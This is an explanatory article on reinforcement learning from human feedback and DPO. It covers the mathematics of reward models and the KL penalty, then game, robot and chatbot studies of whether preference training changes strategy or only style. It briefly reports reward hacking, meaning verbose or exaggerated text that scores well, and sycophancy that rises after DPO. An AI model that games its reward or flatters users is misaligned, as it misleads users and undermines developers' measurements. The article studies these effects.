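# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: whether it steers strategy or style, and its limits in narrow domains

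## How does reinforcement learning from human feedback work?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI model using people's judgements of its outputs. People compare two outputs at a time and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to score any output, and further training then makes the first model more likely to produce high-scoring outputs. Developers apply RLHF mostly to large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It suits goals that people can recognise but cannot write down as a formula, such as a helpful answer or a faithful summary.

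Learning from human ratings and rankings was already an established line of research when Christiano, Leike and colleagues scaled it up to Atari games and simulated robot locomotion in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and needed feedback on less than 1% of the program's interactions with its environment. Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to written summaries in 2020. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI created InstructGPT by fine-tuning its language model GPT-3 on people's comparisons, so that it would follow a broad range of written instructions. Most later chatbots went through roughly the same training stages in the same order.

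Researchers disagree about whether RLHF changes a model's strategy or mostly changes how the model presents answers it would have given anyway. Knowing how RLHF works narrows the possibilities considerably but does not settle the question.

### From raw text to a comparison

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "My left calf has ached for three days, since a long flight. Should I worry?" Most such aches are muscle strains, but a few come from a blood clot in a deep vein, which can travel to the lungs and kill.

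The model is first pretrained on a very large body of text, where it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the text that people wrote. The pretrained model can continue a document fluently, but given the calf question, it might produce an answer or just as easily a second forum post from somebody with a sore knee, because forum posts tend to follow one another. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, attributes factual knowledge and reasoning ability to this stage. If the model can connect flights with clots, it probably learned to do so here.

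The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers to a set of prompts and the model trains to imitate them. The model now reliably answers the calf question instead of extending the forum. Liu and colleagues say this stage teaches basic instruction-following and the desired response style, including format and fluency, so a good part of a chatbot's manner is in place before anyone compares answers. But good demonstrations are expensive to write, and for qualities such as tone or safety there is rarely one correct response for the model to copy.

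After fine-tuning, the model still has a probability distribution over possible answers to the calf question, and the chatbot draws each answer from it. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called the policy. A frozen copy of the policy at this point, called the reference model, is the baseline for measuring how far later training moves the policy.

One draw, answer A, might be "That sounds like a muscle strain. Rest it, stretch gently, and it should settle within a week." Another, answer B, might be "It may be a strain, but pain in one calf after a long flight can also come from a blood clot. Have a doctor look at it today." A rater, the person comparing the answers, picks one. Raters compare answers instead of writing them because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than producing a good one.

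Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which shares its title with the survey, calls the collection of comparisons one of the most opaque parts of the whole process. Companies usually buy the comparisons from a specialist vendor, which follows a long instruction document and delivers them in weekly batches. A contract of about $500,000 is considered small. The answers in each pair should come from the model in training or a close relative, because models write differently and the reward model will have to score answers from the model in training. Raters often mark their preference on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which ruled out ties, but training used only which answer the rater preferred and ignored how strong the preference was.

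That reduction discards how much better the rater thought the chosen answer was, and why. A rater who thinks Answer B might save the patient's life and a rater who finds it slightly better worded both leave a record that B was preferred to A. Lambert also points out that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative, and that every answer in a comparison may be wrong. If both answers to the calf question had diagnosed a strain, the rater would have picked the clearer or friendlier one, and training on any number of such pairs would not teach the model to mention a clot.

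A single choice between two answers can reflect several preferences at once. Liu and colleagues take their running example from PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries gave feedback on answers from 21 language models. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered only "Jacob Zuma". The other answered that, as of its last update, the president was Cyril Ramaphosa, then added that political positions can change and recommended checking a recent source. The rater chose the Ramaphosa answer, which is more accurate but also longer, more courteous and more hedged. The record doesn't show which of these qualities the rater cared about. Separating their effects would require many comparisons in which accuracy, length and courtesy vary independently.

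Raters' choices partly reflect bias. Lambert lists a tendency to let an answer's opening words drive the choice, a preference for length and certain formatting, and sycophancy, which means agreeing with the user's stated beliefs or flattering them at the expense of truth. Length and formatting biases are the easier ones to detect and correct. Sycophancy comes from human habits that raters' instructions seldom cover.

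### From comparisons to a reward

The reward model has to turn a pile of choices into a number for any answer, including answers that no rater ever saw. The usual bridge is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It gives every answer a hidden quality score, or reward, r, and ties the chance that a rater prefers A to B to the difference between the two scores:

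P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B)))

The chance is 50% when the two rewards are equal, and it rises towards 100% as A's reward exceeds the other by a wider margin. The same idea is behind Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

The parameter β represents rater reliability, or how closely a rater's choices follow the true difference in quality. When two answers differ in reward by 1, a rater with β = 1 prefers the better answer 73% of the time, while a rater with β = 0.25 prefers it 56% of the time. At β = 0, the rater is guessing. Standard practice sets β to 1 for every rater, but raters differ in reliability, and a reward model that ignores this can be skewed.

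Fitting the reward model means choosing rewards under which the raters' actual choices come out as probable as possible. For each comparison the training procedure computes a loss,

loss = −log [1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_chosen − r_rejected)))]

and adjusts the reward model to make the average loss smaller. At β = 1, if the reward model puts the chosen answer one point ahead, the loss is 0.31. If it puts the chosen answer one point behind, the loss is 1.31. Each comparison therefore pushes the chosen answer's score up relative to the rejected one's, and pushes hardest where the reward model had the order wrong.

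In a modern system, the reward model is a language model. Engineers take a pretrained one and replace the final layer, which outputs words, with a layer that outputs a single number. The rest of the network turns the prompt and answer into numerical features, 4,096 of them in a mid-sized model such as LLaMA 7B. Liu and colleagues show that if those features stay fixed, fitting the reward model amounts to logistic regression on the differences between two answers' features. The regression gives weight to whichever differences predict raters' choices, and these can be differences in length as easily as differences in medical advice.

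The formula depends only on differences in reward, so adding ten points to every answer changes no predicted choice, and a reward of 3 means nothing on its own. The size of a difference reflects how consistently raters choose, not how much the choice matters. Suppose 90% of raters prefer a neatly formatted answer to a messy one with the same content. At β = 1, the fitted reward gap between them is about 2.2. Now suppose only 56% prefer the answer that sends the calf patient to a doctor, because the rest do not know about clots and find it alarmist. That gap is about 0.24. The gap for formatting is about nine times as large as the gap for the referral, though nobody involved believes formatting is nine times as important.

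To allow further for human error, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, however obvious the comparison, which caps the predicted preference at 95%. In the plain Bradley–Terry formula, the chance of an error approaches zero as the gap between two answers widens, but real people still sometimes press the wrong button.

### Optimising the policy

The last stage uses the reward model to train the policy. The policy generates answers to a sample of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the policy is adjusted to make high-scoring answers more probable. The classic algorithm for this is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much the policy can change in a single step. InstructGPT and Meta's Llama 2 both used it.

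Optimising for the learned reward without any constraint would go wrong, because the reward model is only an estimate. Liu and colleagues write the true value of an answer as the learned reward plus an error. The error may be small on average over the answers that raters compared, but optimisation moves towards whatever scores highest, including answers whose scores are mistakenly high, some of which are unlike anything in the raters' data. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving what it was meant to measure. In language models it can produce repetitive, long-winded or stylistically exaggerated text that scores well but that people dislike.

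For this reason the objective contains a brake:

maximise (expected reward) − λ × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is computed by sampling many answers from the policy, dividing each answer's probability under the policy by its probability under the reference model, and averaging the logarithms of these ratios. The divergence is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they become more different. The KL coefficient λ sets how strongly training penalizes the divergence, so a small λ allows large changes.

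This objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best policy gives every answer the probability

reference probability × exp(r/λ) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Lambert sets out the derivation in full, and the idea behind it is short. Written out, the objective is the average of r − λ log(policy/reference) over the policy's answers. Divide by −λ, and maximising it becomes minimising the average of log(policy/reference) − r/λ. The term r/λ can move inside the logarithm, where it becomes exp(r/λ) multiplying the reference probability. Dividing that product by Z turns it into a proper distribution, at the cost of a constant that no choice of policy affects. What is left is the KL divergence between the policy and this new distribution. A KL divergence is never negative, and it reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best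 policy is the new distribution itself.

Training on this objective reweights the answers the reference model already produces. In a toy version of the calf question, the reference model refers the patient to a doctor in 20% of its answers and reassures them in the other 80%. Half of each kind are warm in tone and half are curt. We can compare a reward model that gives an extra point for a referral, whatever the tone, with one that gives an extra point for warmth, whatever the advice.

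| | Answers that refer | Answers in a warm tone |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 20% | 50% |
| One point for referring, λ = 1 | 40% | 50% |
| One point for referring, λ = 0.25 | 93% | 50% |
| One point for warmth, λ = 1 | 20% | 73% |
| One point for warmth, λ = 0.25 | 20% | 98% |

Every row uses the same algorithm. Whether RLHF changes the advice or only the tone depends on what the reward model learned to score highly, and the size of the change depends on λ. The mathematics allows RLHF to change the substance of an answer but doesn't guarantee that it will. RLHF can also make the advice worse. If raters had found the referral alarming, and the reward model had scored it one point below reassurance, referrals would fall to 8% at λ = 1 and to less than 1% at λ = 0.25.

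The divergence penalty limits how far the policy moves. In the same example, going from 20% referrals to 93% raises the expected reward by 0.73 and the divergence by 1.27 units. At λ = 1, the added penalty is larger than the added reward, and the best policy stops at 40% referrals. At λ = 0.25, the added penalty is only 0.32, well below the added reward, so the move to 93% is worthwhile.

An answer that the reference model would never give stays out of reach, because multiplying a probability of zero by anything leaves zero. But a rare answer can become likely if its reward is high enough. Raising it from one in ten thousand to even odds takes a reward advantage of about 9.2 at λ = 1, but only about 2.3 at λ = 0.25. In practice, the policy must also produce the answer during training before the reward model can score it.

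The formula describes the optimum for each prompt separately, and real training only approaches it. A neural network also uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on the calf question will shift the answers to thousands of other questions in ways the formula doesn't describe.

### Skipping the reward model

The exact solution has a second use, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced and which now goes by the initials DPO. If the best policy follows from the reward, then the reward follows from the best policy. Rearranging the solution gives r = λ log(policy/reference) + λ log Z. The trouble is Z, a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute. But the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards, and two answers to the same prompt share the same Z, so it cancels. What remains is a formula for the raters' choices with no reward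 model in it:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ[log(policy_A/reference_A) − log(policy_B/reference_B)]))

Here β is 1, and policy_A is the probability that the policy gives to answer A. Suppose training has doubled the probability of the referral and halved that of the reassurance. At λ = 1 the implied reward gap is log 4, about 1.39, and the implied chance that a rater prefers the referral is 80%. DPO adjusts the policy directly until these implied chances fit the recorded choices as well as possible, using the same loss as before. It needs no separate reward model, and the policy generates no new answers during training. (Papers on DPO usually write β for the KL coefficient λ, an easy thing to trip over, since work on rater reliability uses β for something else entirely.)

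DPO's simple loss depends only on the margin between the chosen and the rejected answer. Lambert notes that training often lowers the probability of both, the rejected one faster, and the lost probability may shift to answers that no rater compared. DPO in its basic form also learns from a fixed set of answers, often from earlier or different models, while PPO keeps sampling from the policy as it changes. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, DPO performed as well as PPO-based training or better, with almost no tuning. Lambert considers the choice between such algorithms far less important than the starting model and the data. That seems the right emphasis here, since both methods aim at the same objective and learn from the same kind of comparison. Both can be called "preference training".

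### Preference training beside other rewards

Language models now go through other kinds of reinforcement learning besides preference training. When a program can check an answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers can set the reward to 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. Liu and colleagues call this reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards and give the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 as a prominent example. It removes the noise of human judgement, but a model working on hard problems may seldom pass and so has little to learn from. They regard it as a complement to RLHF rather than a replacement, because it works only where someone can verify the output objectively, and even there it captures a narrow notion of quality. It doesn't cover the calf question, because a scan can settle whether the patient had a clot, but not whether the advice was right given what the patient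 had typed. For questions like this, developers also use rubrics, which are written lists of criteria that a grader, often another model, uses to mark an answer.

People also provide less of the feedback than they used to. According to Lambert, most popular datasets for DPO-style training now contain the choices of a strong language model instead of a person's. Some datasets are made without judging individual answers at all. For the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, developers took the chosen answers from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected answers from a related model with 0.6 billion, assuming the larger model's answers would be better. How the leading companies divide the work between people and models is not public.

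### Style, strategy and capability

In the toy example, it was easy to separate what an answer advised from how it sounded. This is harder with real answers, and the argument over how deeply preference training changes a model depends on where one draws the line between the two.

Style is what can change in an answer without changing its claims or decisions, such as its length, format and tone. One way to check whether two answers differ only in style is to list the claims and recommendations in each and see whether the lists match.

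Strategy is the pattern of choices that determines what gets done or advised. A game-playing program might choose which route to take, and a chatbot might choose which treatment to recommend or which argument to make. A model that refers one patient with a calf complaint and reassures the next may only be sampling different answers from an unchanged distribution. But if its referral rate rises from 20% to 93% over many such patients, its strategy has changed.

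A model's capability is what it can do when elicited well, for instance with a careful prompt or by taking the best of many attempts. The model in the toy example could already refer patients before training, and did so one time in five. Training changed how often it used that ability. A model that had never connected flights with clots would need a new capability, which raters could not easily supply by choosing between its answers.

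A hedge can be either style or content. The preferred answer in the PRISM example named Ramaphosa and then recommended checking a recent source. If the model adds that recommendation to everything it writes, the hedge is style, because a reader learns nothing from it about this answer in particular. But if a model writes "probably" on questions where it is right 70% of the time and omits the word where it is right 99% of the time, the hedge is informative. It is part of the claim, and training that removed it would change the content of the model's answers. Distinguishing the two kinds of hedge requires collecting many answers and checking whether the hedges fall where the errors are. The same evidence bears on strategy when the doubt affects what the model does, such as whether it declines to answer or sends the reader to someone better placed to judge.

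Longer reasoning is harder to classify as style or strategy. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and training can make that reasoning longer. The extra length is a matter of style if the final answers stay the same, but of strategy if it changes how the model tackles the problem, for example by leading it to check a second diagnosis and change its answer. An experimenter can test this by cutting the reasoning short and seeing whether the answers change. Even if they do, the gain need not be a new capability. If the model could reach the same answers before this training when prompted to work step by step, training only made it work that way by default.

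A final example is a doctor, or a chatbot in a doctor's place, choosing between reassuring a patient and referring them. This is a choice of strategy, since one patient waits at home and the other goes to a clinic. It can look like a choice of style because reassurance tends to sound warm and referral tends to sound grave, and the difference can be as small as "see someone if it doesn't improve" against "see someone today". Warm and curt versions of the same referral differ only in style, even if the curt one annoys the patient into ignoring it, because the distinction depends on an answer's content and not its effects. Style can therefore have serious consequences. This distinction lets an experimenter hold the advice fixed, vary the manner, and measure what raters reward. Without it, a reward model that had learned to score a soothing tone highly could be mistaken for one that had learned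 when a patient can safely stay at home.

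## Can human preferences make an agent adopt a chosen strategy?

Human preferences can change an agent's strategy, sometimes completely, but only if the agent already uses the chosen strategy occasionally or can reach it in small steps that raters recognise as progress. An agent here is a model that acts, for instance by playing a game or moving a robot arm. Games and robots are good tests because an observer can count how often the agent uses each strategy, and won't mistake a change of tone for a change of strategy.

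### Common strategies and rare ones

Suppose a game character has to get into a castle. It has learned from recordings of human players to charge the front gate in 70% of games, climb the wall in 25% and crawl through the sewer in 5%. Raters like the sewer best, and the reward model gives the gate 0 points, the wall 1 and the sewer 2. At λ = 0.5, the formula for the best policy multiplies the three probabilities by 1, 7.4 and 54.6, then rescales them to sum to 1.

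| Strategy | Reward | Reference model | Best policy at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 0 | 70% | 13% |
| Wall | 1 | 25% | 35% |
| Sewer | 2 | 5% | 52% |

The sewer goes from the rarest route to the most common. If there were a fourth strategy, bribing a guard, that earned a reward of 5 but that the character tried only once in a million games, its multiplier would be about 22,000. The best policy would still bribe the guard in only 0.4% of games because the strategy's starting probability is so small.

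At λ = 0.25, the best policy would bribe the guard in 75% of games, but training can only reinforce a bribe that the character tries. In 10,000 games, the character would have about a 1% chance of ever trying one, while it would try the sewer about 500 times. Raters comparing recorded games would almost certainly never see a bribe, so the reward model would have little basis for scoring one correctly.

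Human preferences are therefore good for selecting among strategies that a model already uses, but not among those it almost never tries. The example treats each strategy as a single choice, but most strategies consist of many smaller actions. If raters can tell a half-finished attempt from no attempt, they may be able to lead the agent to a new strategy in stages.

### Learning from scratch

The agents in Christiano and colleagues' 2017 experiments began by acting at random, so they had no learned behaviours to choose from and no reference model to stay close to. The researchers picked three behaviours that had no reward function and rated the agents' attempts themselves. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. A simulated two-legged runner learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. In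 the Atari driving game Enduro, an agent learned to keep level with other cars from about 1,300 comparisons, although changes in the background disrupted this.

Enduro normally rewards overtaking, and in a separate experiment hired contractors taught an agent to overtake. The two sets of preferences pushed the same algorithm towards different strategies in the same game. An agent trained on the game's own score was slow to learn overtaking, which is hard to discover by random driving. The contractors tended to favour any progress towards passing a car, and the agent trained on their choices outperformed the one trained on the score. This was a single training run with human raters, but it shows how people can reward the early steps of a strategy before the agent can carry it out.

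Raters have to keep comparing clips of the agent's behavior as it changes. In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, using a program that picked the higher-scoring clip. On Pong, a table-tennis game, the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The reward model had learned only part of the goal from the early clips.

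Short clips can also hide a strategy. On the puzzle-like game Qbert, agents trained on human comparisons never got past the first level. The researchers suspected that the clips were too confusing to judge.

### Three jumppads in Bleeding Edge

Language models already have a large repertoire when preference training starts, so the 2017 agents are a poor guide to them. Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) provide a closer parallel in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, where they put a game-playing agent through the same training stages as a chatbot. They used Bleeding Edge, a team combat game for the Xbox in which each player starts at one of four nearby points on a small island. Three jumppads (left, middle and right) launch players onto different parts of the main island. Players choose a jumppad based on where their opponents are, so the choice is strategic. Reaching one takes about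 ten seconds of good play, and an agent pressing buttons at random never gets there.

In the equivalent of pretraining, a model with 103 million parameters learned to imitate human players by predicting their controller inputs from the images on screen, using 9,875 hours of recorded play. This base agent reached one of the three jumppads in 56% of 1,000 test runs, most often the middle one, as human players did. Jelley and colleagues then fine-tuned it on 300 successful runs, 100 for each jumppad. Its success rate rose to 89%, with the successes spread fairly evenly over the three.

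Up to this point the agent could reach every jumppad but did not favor any of them. The researchers recorded 2,400 of its runs and set aside 1,000 to train reward models. They rated the runs automatically, ranking those that reached the chosen jumppad first, those that reached another jumppad second, and those that reached none last. Within each group, faster runs ranked higher. After training on about 100 comparisons, a reward model built on the agent's own network correctly predicted more than 90% of these preferences on unseen runs. The researchers estimate that a person could make that many comparisons in under an hour.

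Reward models built on the agent's network did better than those trained on random projections of the screen images. When the target was the right jumppad, the accuracy of the random-projection models fell to about 20% as comparisons were added, far worse than guessing. Most of the agent's successful runs to the right had begun at one starting point, and Jelley and colleagues suggest that the reward model had learned to reward short runs from that point instead of runs to the right. A reward model can thus learn to reward a circumstance that accompanies a strategy instead of the strategy itself, even when every comparison is correct.

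In the last stage, the agent played 9,600 episodes, about a day of continuous play, and training reinforced each run according to the reward model's score. When the target was the left jumppad, the agent learned to go left consistently, even with the reward model trained on only 100 comparisons. More comparisons generally gave better results. When the target was the right jumppad, the agent reached it in only about 40% of runs after the same amount of training.

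The fine-tuned agent's behaviour was lopsided, even though the two tasks look like mirror images. Its runs to the left jumppad began about equally often at all four starting points, but only 1% of its successful runs to the right began at the two right-hand points. If about 300 in every 1,000 runs went right, that is about three of the roughly 500 runs that began at those points. So although going right was a common strategy overall, training seldom had a success from those points to reinforce. An agent that always went right from the left-hand points and never from the right-hand ones would score 50%, not far above the observed 40%.

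Jelley and colleagues found the penalty for moving away from the reference model unnecessary and left it out, so it can't explain the failure. Instead, they limited the agent's drift by training only the last part of its network. When they started from the base agent, whose routes were more varied, it learned left and right more evenly, but more slowly and with lower final success. Fine-tuning had made the agent more competent but removed some of the variety that later training needed.

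An extra stage, called preference fine-tuning, corrected the imbalance. The reward model scored the 1,000 training runs, and the agent learned to imitate the top 20% before playing further. Imitation only partly changed its habits, but the agent then succeeded often enough for reinforcement learning to complete the change. With the same day of training, the final agents reached the chosen jumppad, left or right, in nearly 100% of runs. These results come from the reward models trained on about 500,000 comparisons, every possible pairing of the 1,000 training runs, which is more than any rater would make one at a time.

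The experiment shows that preference training can make an agent that used several strategies about equally choose one almost every time. It is less clear how well this result carries over to human feedback. The project's website calls the final stage "Synthetic RLHF" because a rule that never made a mistake replaced the raters. The preferred jumppad was also fixed in advance, so the comparisons required no judgement about when to use it, and anyone watching a run could see whether it had succeeded. A harder test would ask raters which jumppad was right given the opposing team's positions, which a novice might well get wrong. In December 2025, Jelley and colleagues revised the paper as a position paper, which argues that developers should train agents in general the way they train language models and presents the game as a proof of concept.

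### Experiments with human raters

Synthetic preferences are common in this field. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) surveyed 45 studies of preference learning from 2012 to 2024. Fewer than half tested their methods on people other than the authors, and only 41% of the studies that did included non-experts. The paper's own experiment recruited 16 people to teach agents two simple balancing tasks, with 40 or 48 comparisons for each. A computer-science background had no significant effect, but 12 of the 16 participants worked or studied in AI or machine learning, so the experiment was unlikely to detect one.

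More recently, in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) used human preferences to train a drone to fly powerloops, which are consecutive vertical loops. One person compared 1,064 pairs of simulated flights and gave a usable answer on 1,000 of them. Rating and training together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. The resulting policy flew the loops on a real 220-gram drone without further training. The team then used human preferences to teach a vertical figure-eight, with no hand-written reward and the same training settings.

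The rater had also written a reward formula for the powerloop, which matched the rater's own choices only 60.7% of the time, excluding ties. Merk and colleagues conclude that comparisons can capture qualities that are hard to write down, such as smoothness and timing. That is plausible, but with a single rater it is hard to tell how much of the mismatch came from the rater's inconsistency. Other experiments also suggest that a formula misses some of what people want. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight participants often gave different ratings to runs that the task's own reward scored about the same. In *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), agents trained on human feedback that was pooled and converted into comparisons outperformed those trained on expert-designed rewards in the more complex tasks.

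Rare strategies were also a problem for the drone. During training, agents often failed to get beyond an initial half-flip, and a preference between two half-flips cannot directly reward a complete loop. Merk and colleagues trained five reward models at once and gave the agent a bonus for entering states where the five models' predictions differed, which encouraged it to try manoeuvres that the rater had not yet clearly judged. With synthetic preferences derived from the hand-written formula, the full method reached 88.4% of the score of an agent trained directly on that formula, compared with 55.2% for standard preference training. Both figures are averages of three runs that varied widely.

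In robotics, raters may also have to say which aspect of a strategy they prefer. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, give the example of a robot moving toast to a plate. One run uses the gripper's fingers, which is unhygienic, and another uses the spatula but drops the toast. They let raters compare the runs separately on hygiene, speed, quality of plating and whatever else they thought relevant, instead of asking which run was better overall. The reward model learned a separate score for each aspect. The policy then learned to imitate recorded runs labelled with their scores, so that a user could later request a high score on any aspect.

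On the toast task, this policy succeeded in 70% of trials, while a policy trained on a similar number of "better overall" judgements succeeded in 10%. To test steering, the researchers collected ratings on 250 pairs of runs in which the robot put a cube into one of three bowls. When they requested a particular bowl, the robot chose it 81% of the time, compared with 33% for plain imitation, the rate expected by chance. Policies trained on overall preferences did little better than chance at best, but "better overall" judgements don't specify a bowl. The researchers ran only 20 trials for each method, and members of the research team collected the preferences.

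In the same paper, Torne and colleagues used a simulated task to test a strategy that was missing from the demonstrations. The demonstrations showed a robot placing a nut on the left peg, sometimes quickly and sometimes slowly, but on the right peg only slowly. When asked for both speed and the right peg, the policy trained on separate preferences succeeded every time and took about 253 time steps, while policies trained on overall preferences took more than 390. This case is more hopeful than the bribed guard because the agent had seen speed and the right peg separately and could combine them.

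### Supplying what the agent would not try

When an agent lacks even the parts of a strategy, a person can supply them directly. In *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a human operator takes over when a robot goes wrong. Training treats the operator's action as preferred to the one the policy would have chosen at that moment, so the robot doesn't need to have found the preferred action itself. Across five tasks on real robots, the method raised the average success rate by 24.5%. However, the operator must be able to perform the task, so the method loses one of the main advantages of comparing outputs, which is that people can judge tasks they can't perform themselves.

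A rough hand-written reward can also help an agent learn from preferences. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers made 400 comparisons for a simulated robot learning to open a window. A method that started with a simple reward and used the comparisons to correct it learned faster and succeeded more often than a standard preference-learning method, which did poorly with so few comparisons. The volunteers could see a score above each clip as a guide, which probably made the comparisons easier than judging the movement alone.

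Game developers can avoid using raters if they know how to reward the strategy they want. *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (2026) describes agents for the racing game Gran Turismo 7 and the adventure game Horizon Forbidden West that change how they play on request. For Horizon, the developers wrote rewards for different combat styles, which are strategies in the sense used here because they change what the agent does in a fight. They also built scenarios against 19 kinds of enemy machine so that the agent could practice each style in situations that call for it. Extra practice from the right-hand starting points might have helped the Bleeding Edge agent in the same way.

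## How much of what preference training changes in a language model is style?

Much of the change is style, but preference training can also change how often a model's answers are correct. It tends to make answers longer and more heavily formatted, which people favour when comparing answers. It has also raised scores on mathematics tests, where good presentation earns no marks for a wrong answer. No study gives a reliable overall percentage, partly because researchers disagree about what counts as superficial.

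### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The best-known statement of the style-only view is the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining. Alignment, meaning all the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, then teaches the model which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people, such as helpful replies instead of forum threads. If that is right, a small number of examples should be enough to align a model.

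"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tests the idea that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment mostly teaches it style and format. LIMA is a pretrained LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters, fine-tuned on just 1,000 examples, 750 of them from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, with no preference training. Crowd workers compared its answers to 300 prompts with those of other systems. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time.

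LIMA shows that a few good demonstrations can produce a capable chatbot. It provides little evidence about RLHF, because the experiment tested only supervised fine-tuning and DaVinci003 started from a different pretrained model. Also, the crowd workers were comparing chat answers, where style matters a lot.

Style can determine which answer a judge prefers, even in mathematics. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 chat examples and another on 1,000 worked school maths problems. The maths-trained copy solved 46.5% of new problems and the chat-trained copy solved 14.7%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's judging instructions, it chose the chat-trained copy's answer 84.4% of the time and the maths-trained copy's 0.24% of the time.

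Raghavendra and colleagues also counted each kind of mistake as the training set grew. Formatting mistakes had largely levelled off after 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes kept falling as the set grew into the thousands. This is good evidence against the idea that a handful of examples teaches a model all it can usefully learn after pretraining. But this experiment also used supervised fine-tuning, and preference training could behave differently.

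### Longer answers and favoured phrases

*Beyond “Just Style”*, Lambert's appendix to the RLHF textbook, prints two answers to the question "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?" The first is from the open model Tülu 3 70B after supervised fine-tuning, and the second is from the same model after DPO. The first answer is four paragraphs of plain prose. The second is nearly twice as long, with bold labels, numbered lists of methods and challenges, and a bulleted list of applications, even though the developers used a version of DPO that corrects for length.

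Lambert describes the information in the two answers as similar, but there is at least one useful difference. Only the DPO answer explains that an agent can work out a reward function from people's comparisons, which is central to the method. The extra length is mostly style, but it also adds some content.

Length was the first stylistic effect of RLHF that researchers studied closely. Singhal and colleagues reported in 2023 that much of the measured gain from preference optimisation came from longer answers. Several automatic chat benchmarks, including AlpacaEval, now correct for length. According to Lambert, longer answers can feel more thorough or trustworthy to people who judge them quickly, and training on the average rater's choices teaches the model the same preference.

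*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 530 of the people whose ratings make up the PRISM dataset. It used DPO to train two versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on those ratings. One version learned from everyone's ratings pooled together, and the other also learned a separate profile for each person. Participants chatted with both versions, the original model, and a model that had a description of the participant in its prompt, without knowing which was which.

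After one answer from each model, participants picked the personalised DPO model 31.8% of the time, the pooled DPO model 28.5%, the original 22.0% and the prompted model 17.7%. The DPO models' first answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the original, even though the PRISM ratings covered answers from models told to stay below 50 words. Each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being picked by 1.57. When the researchers adjusted for length, the pooled model's advantage shrank sharply, but the personalised model kept a significant lead over the original.

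GPT-5.4 also scored every conversation for four traits on a scale from 1 to 10. Scores for three of the traits rose after DPO, and higher scores on those three went with higher ratings from participants. Multiplying each trait's rise by how strongly it was associated with ratings gives a rough idea of how much the trait mattered.

| Trait | Rise after DPO | Rating points (out of 100) per point of the trait | Product |
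|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Sycophancy | 0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | 0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |

Each trait's link to ratings is estimated with length and the other traits held fixed. Relationship-seeking means posing as a friend instead of a tool, and is largely a matter of tone. Sycophancy can be tone, as in flattering someone, or content, as in endorsing their mistake. Specificity, which means giving concrete advice suited to the question, is mostly content, and it has the largest product of the three. The links to ratings are correlations, so the products are only a guide. Kirk and colleagues started from a model that Meta had already preference-trained, so they measured the effect of a further round.

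Raters may also favour particular phrases. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) examines contrasts such as "not X but Y" and "X rather than Y", which many readers now take as signs of machine writing. In research papers on language technology, "rather than" was about seven times as frequent in 2026 as in 2019. "Not X but Y" rose much less, from 0.097 to 0.126 uses per 1,000 words.

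To see whether preference data could be responsible, they examined four public datasets, adjusting for answer length. In all four, answers containing "not only X but Y" had higher odds of being chosen, by between 13% and 41%. The plainer "not X but Y" raised the odds by 25% in one of the two datasets with human raters, made little difference in the other, and lowered the odds in the two datasets judged by GPT-4 or GPT-4o.

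Zamaraeva and colleagues then tested four open reward models on 424 sentences containing "rather than". They replaced the contrast in each sentence with another clause of about the same length. The reward models scored the original higher in roughly 70% of cases, so length can't fully explain the preference, although the replacement also changed what the sentence said.

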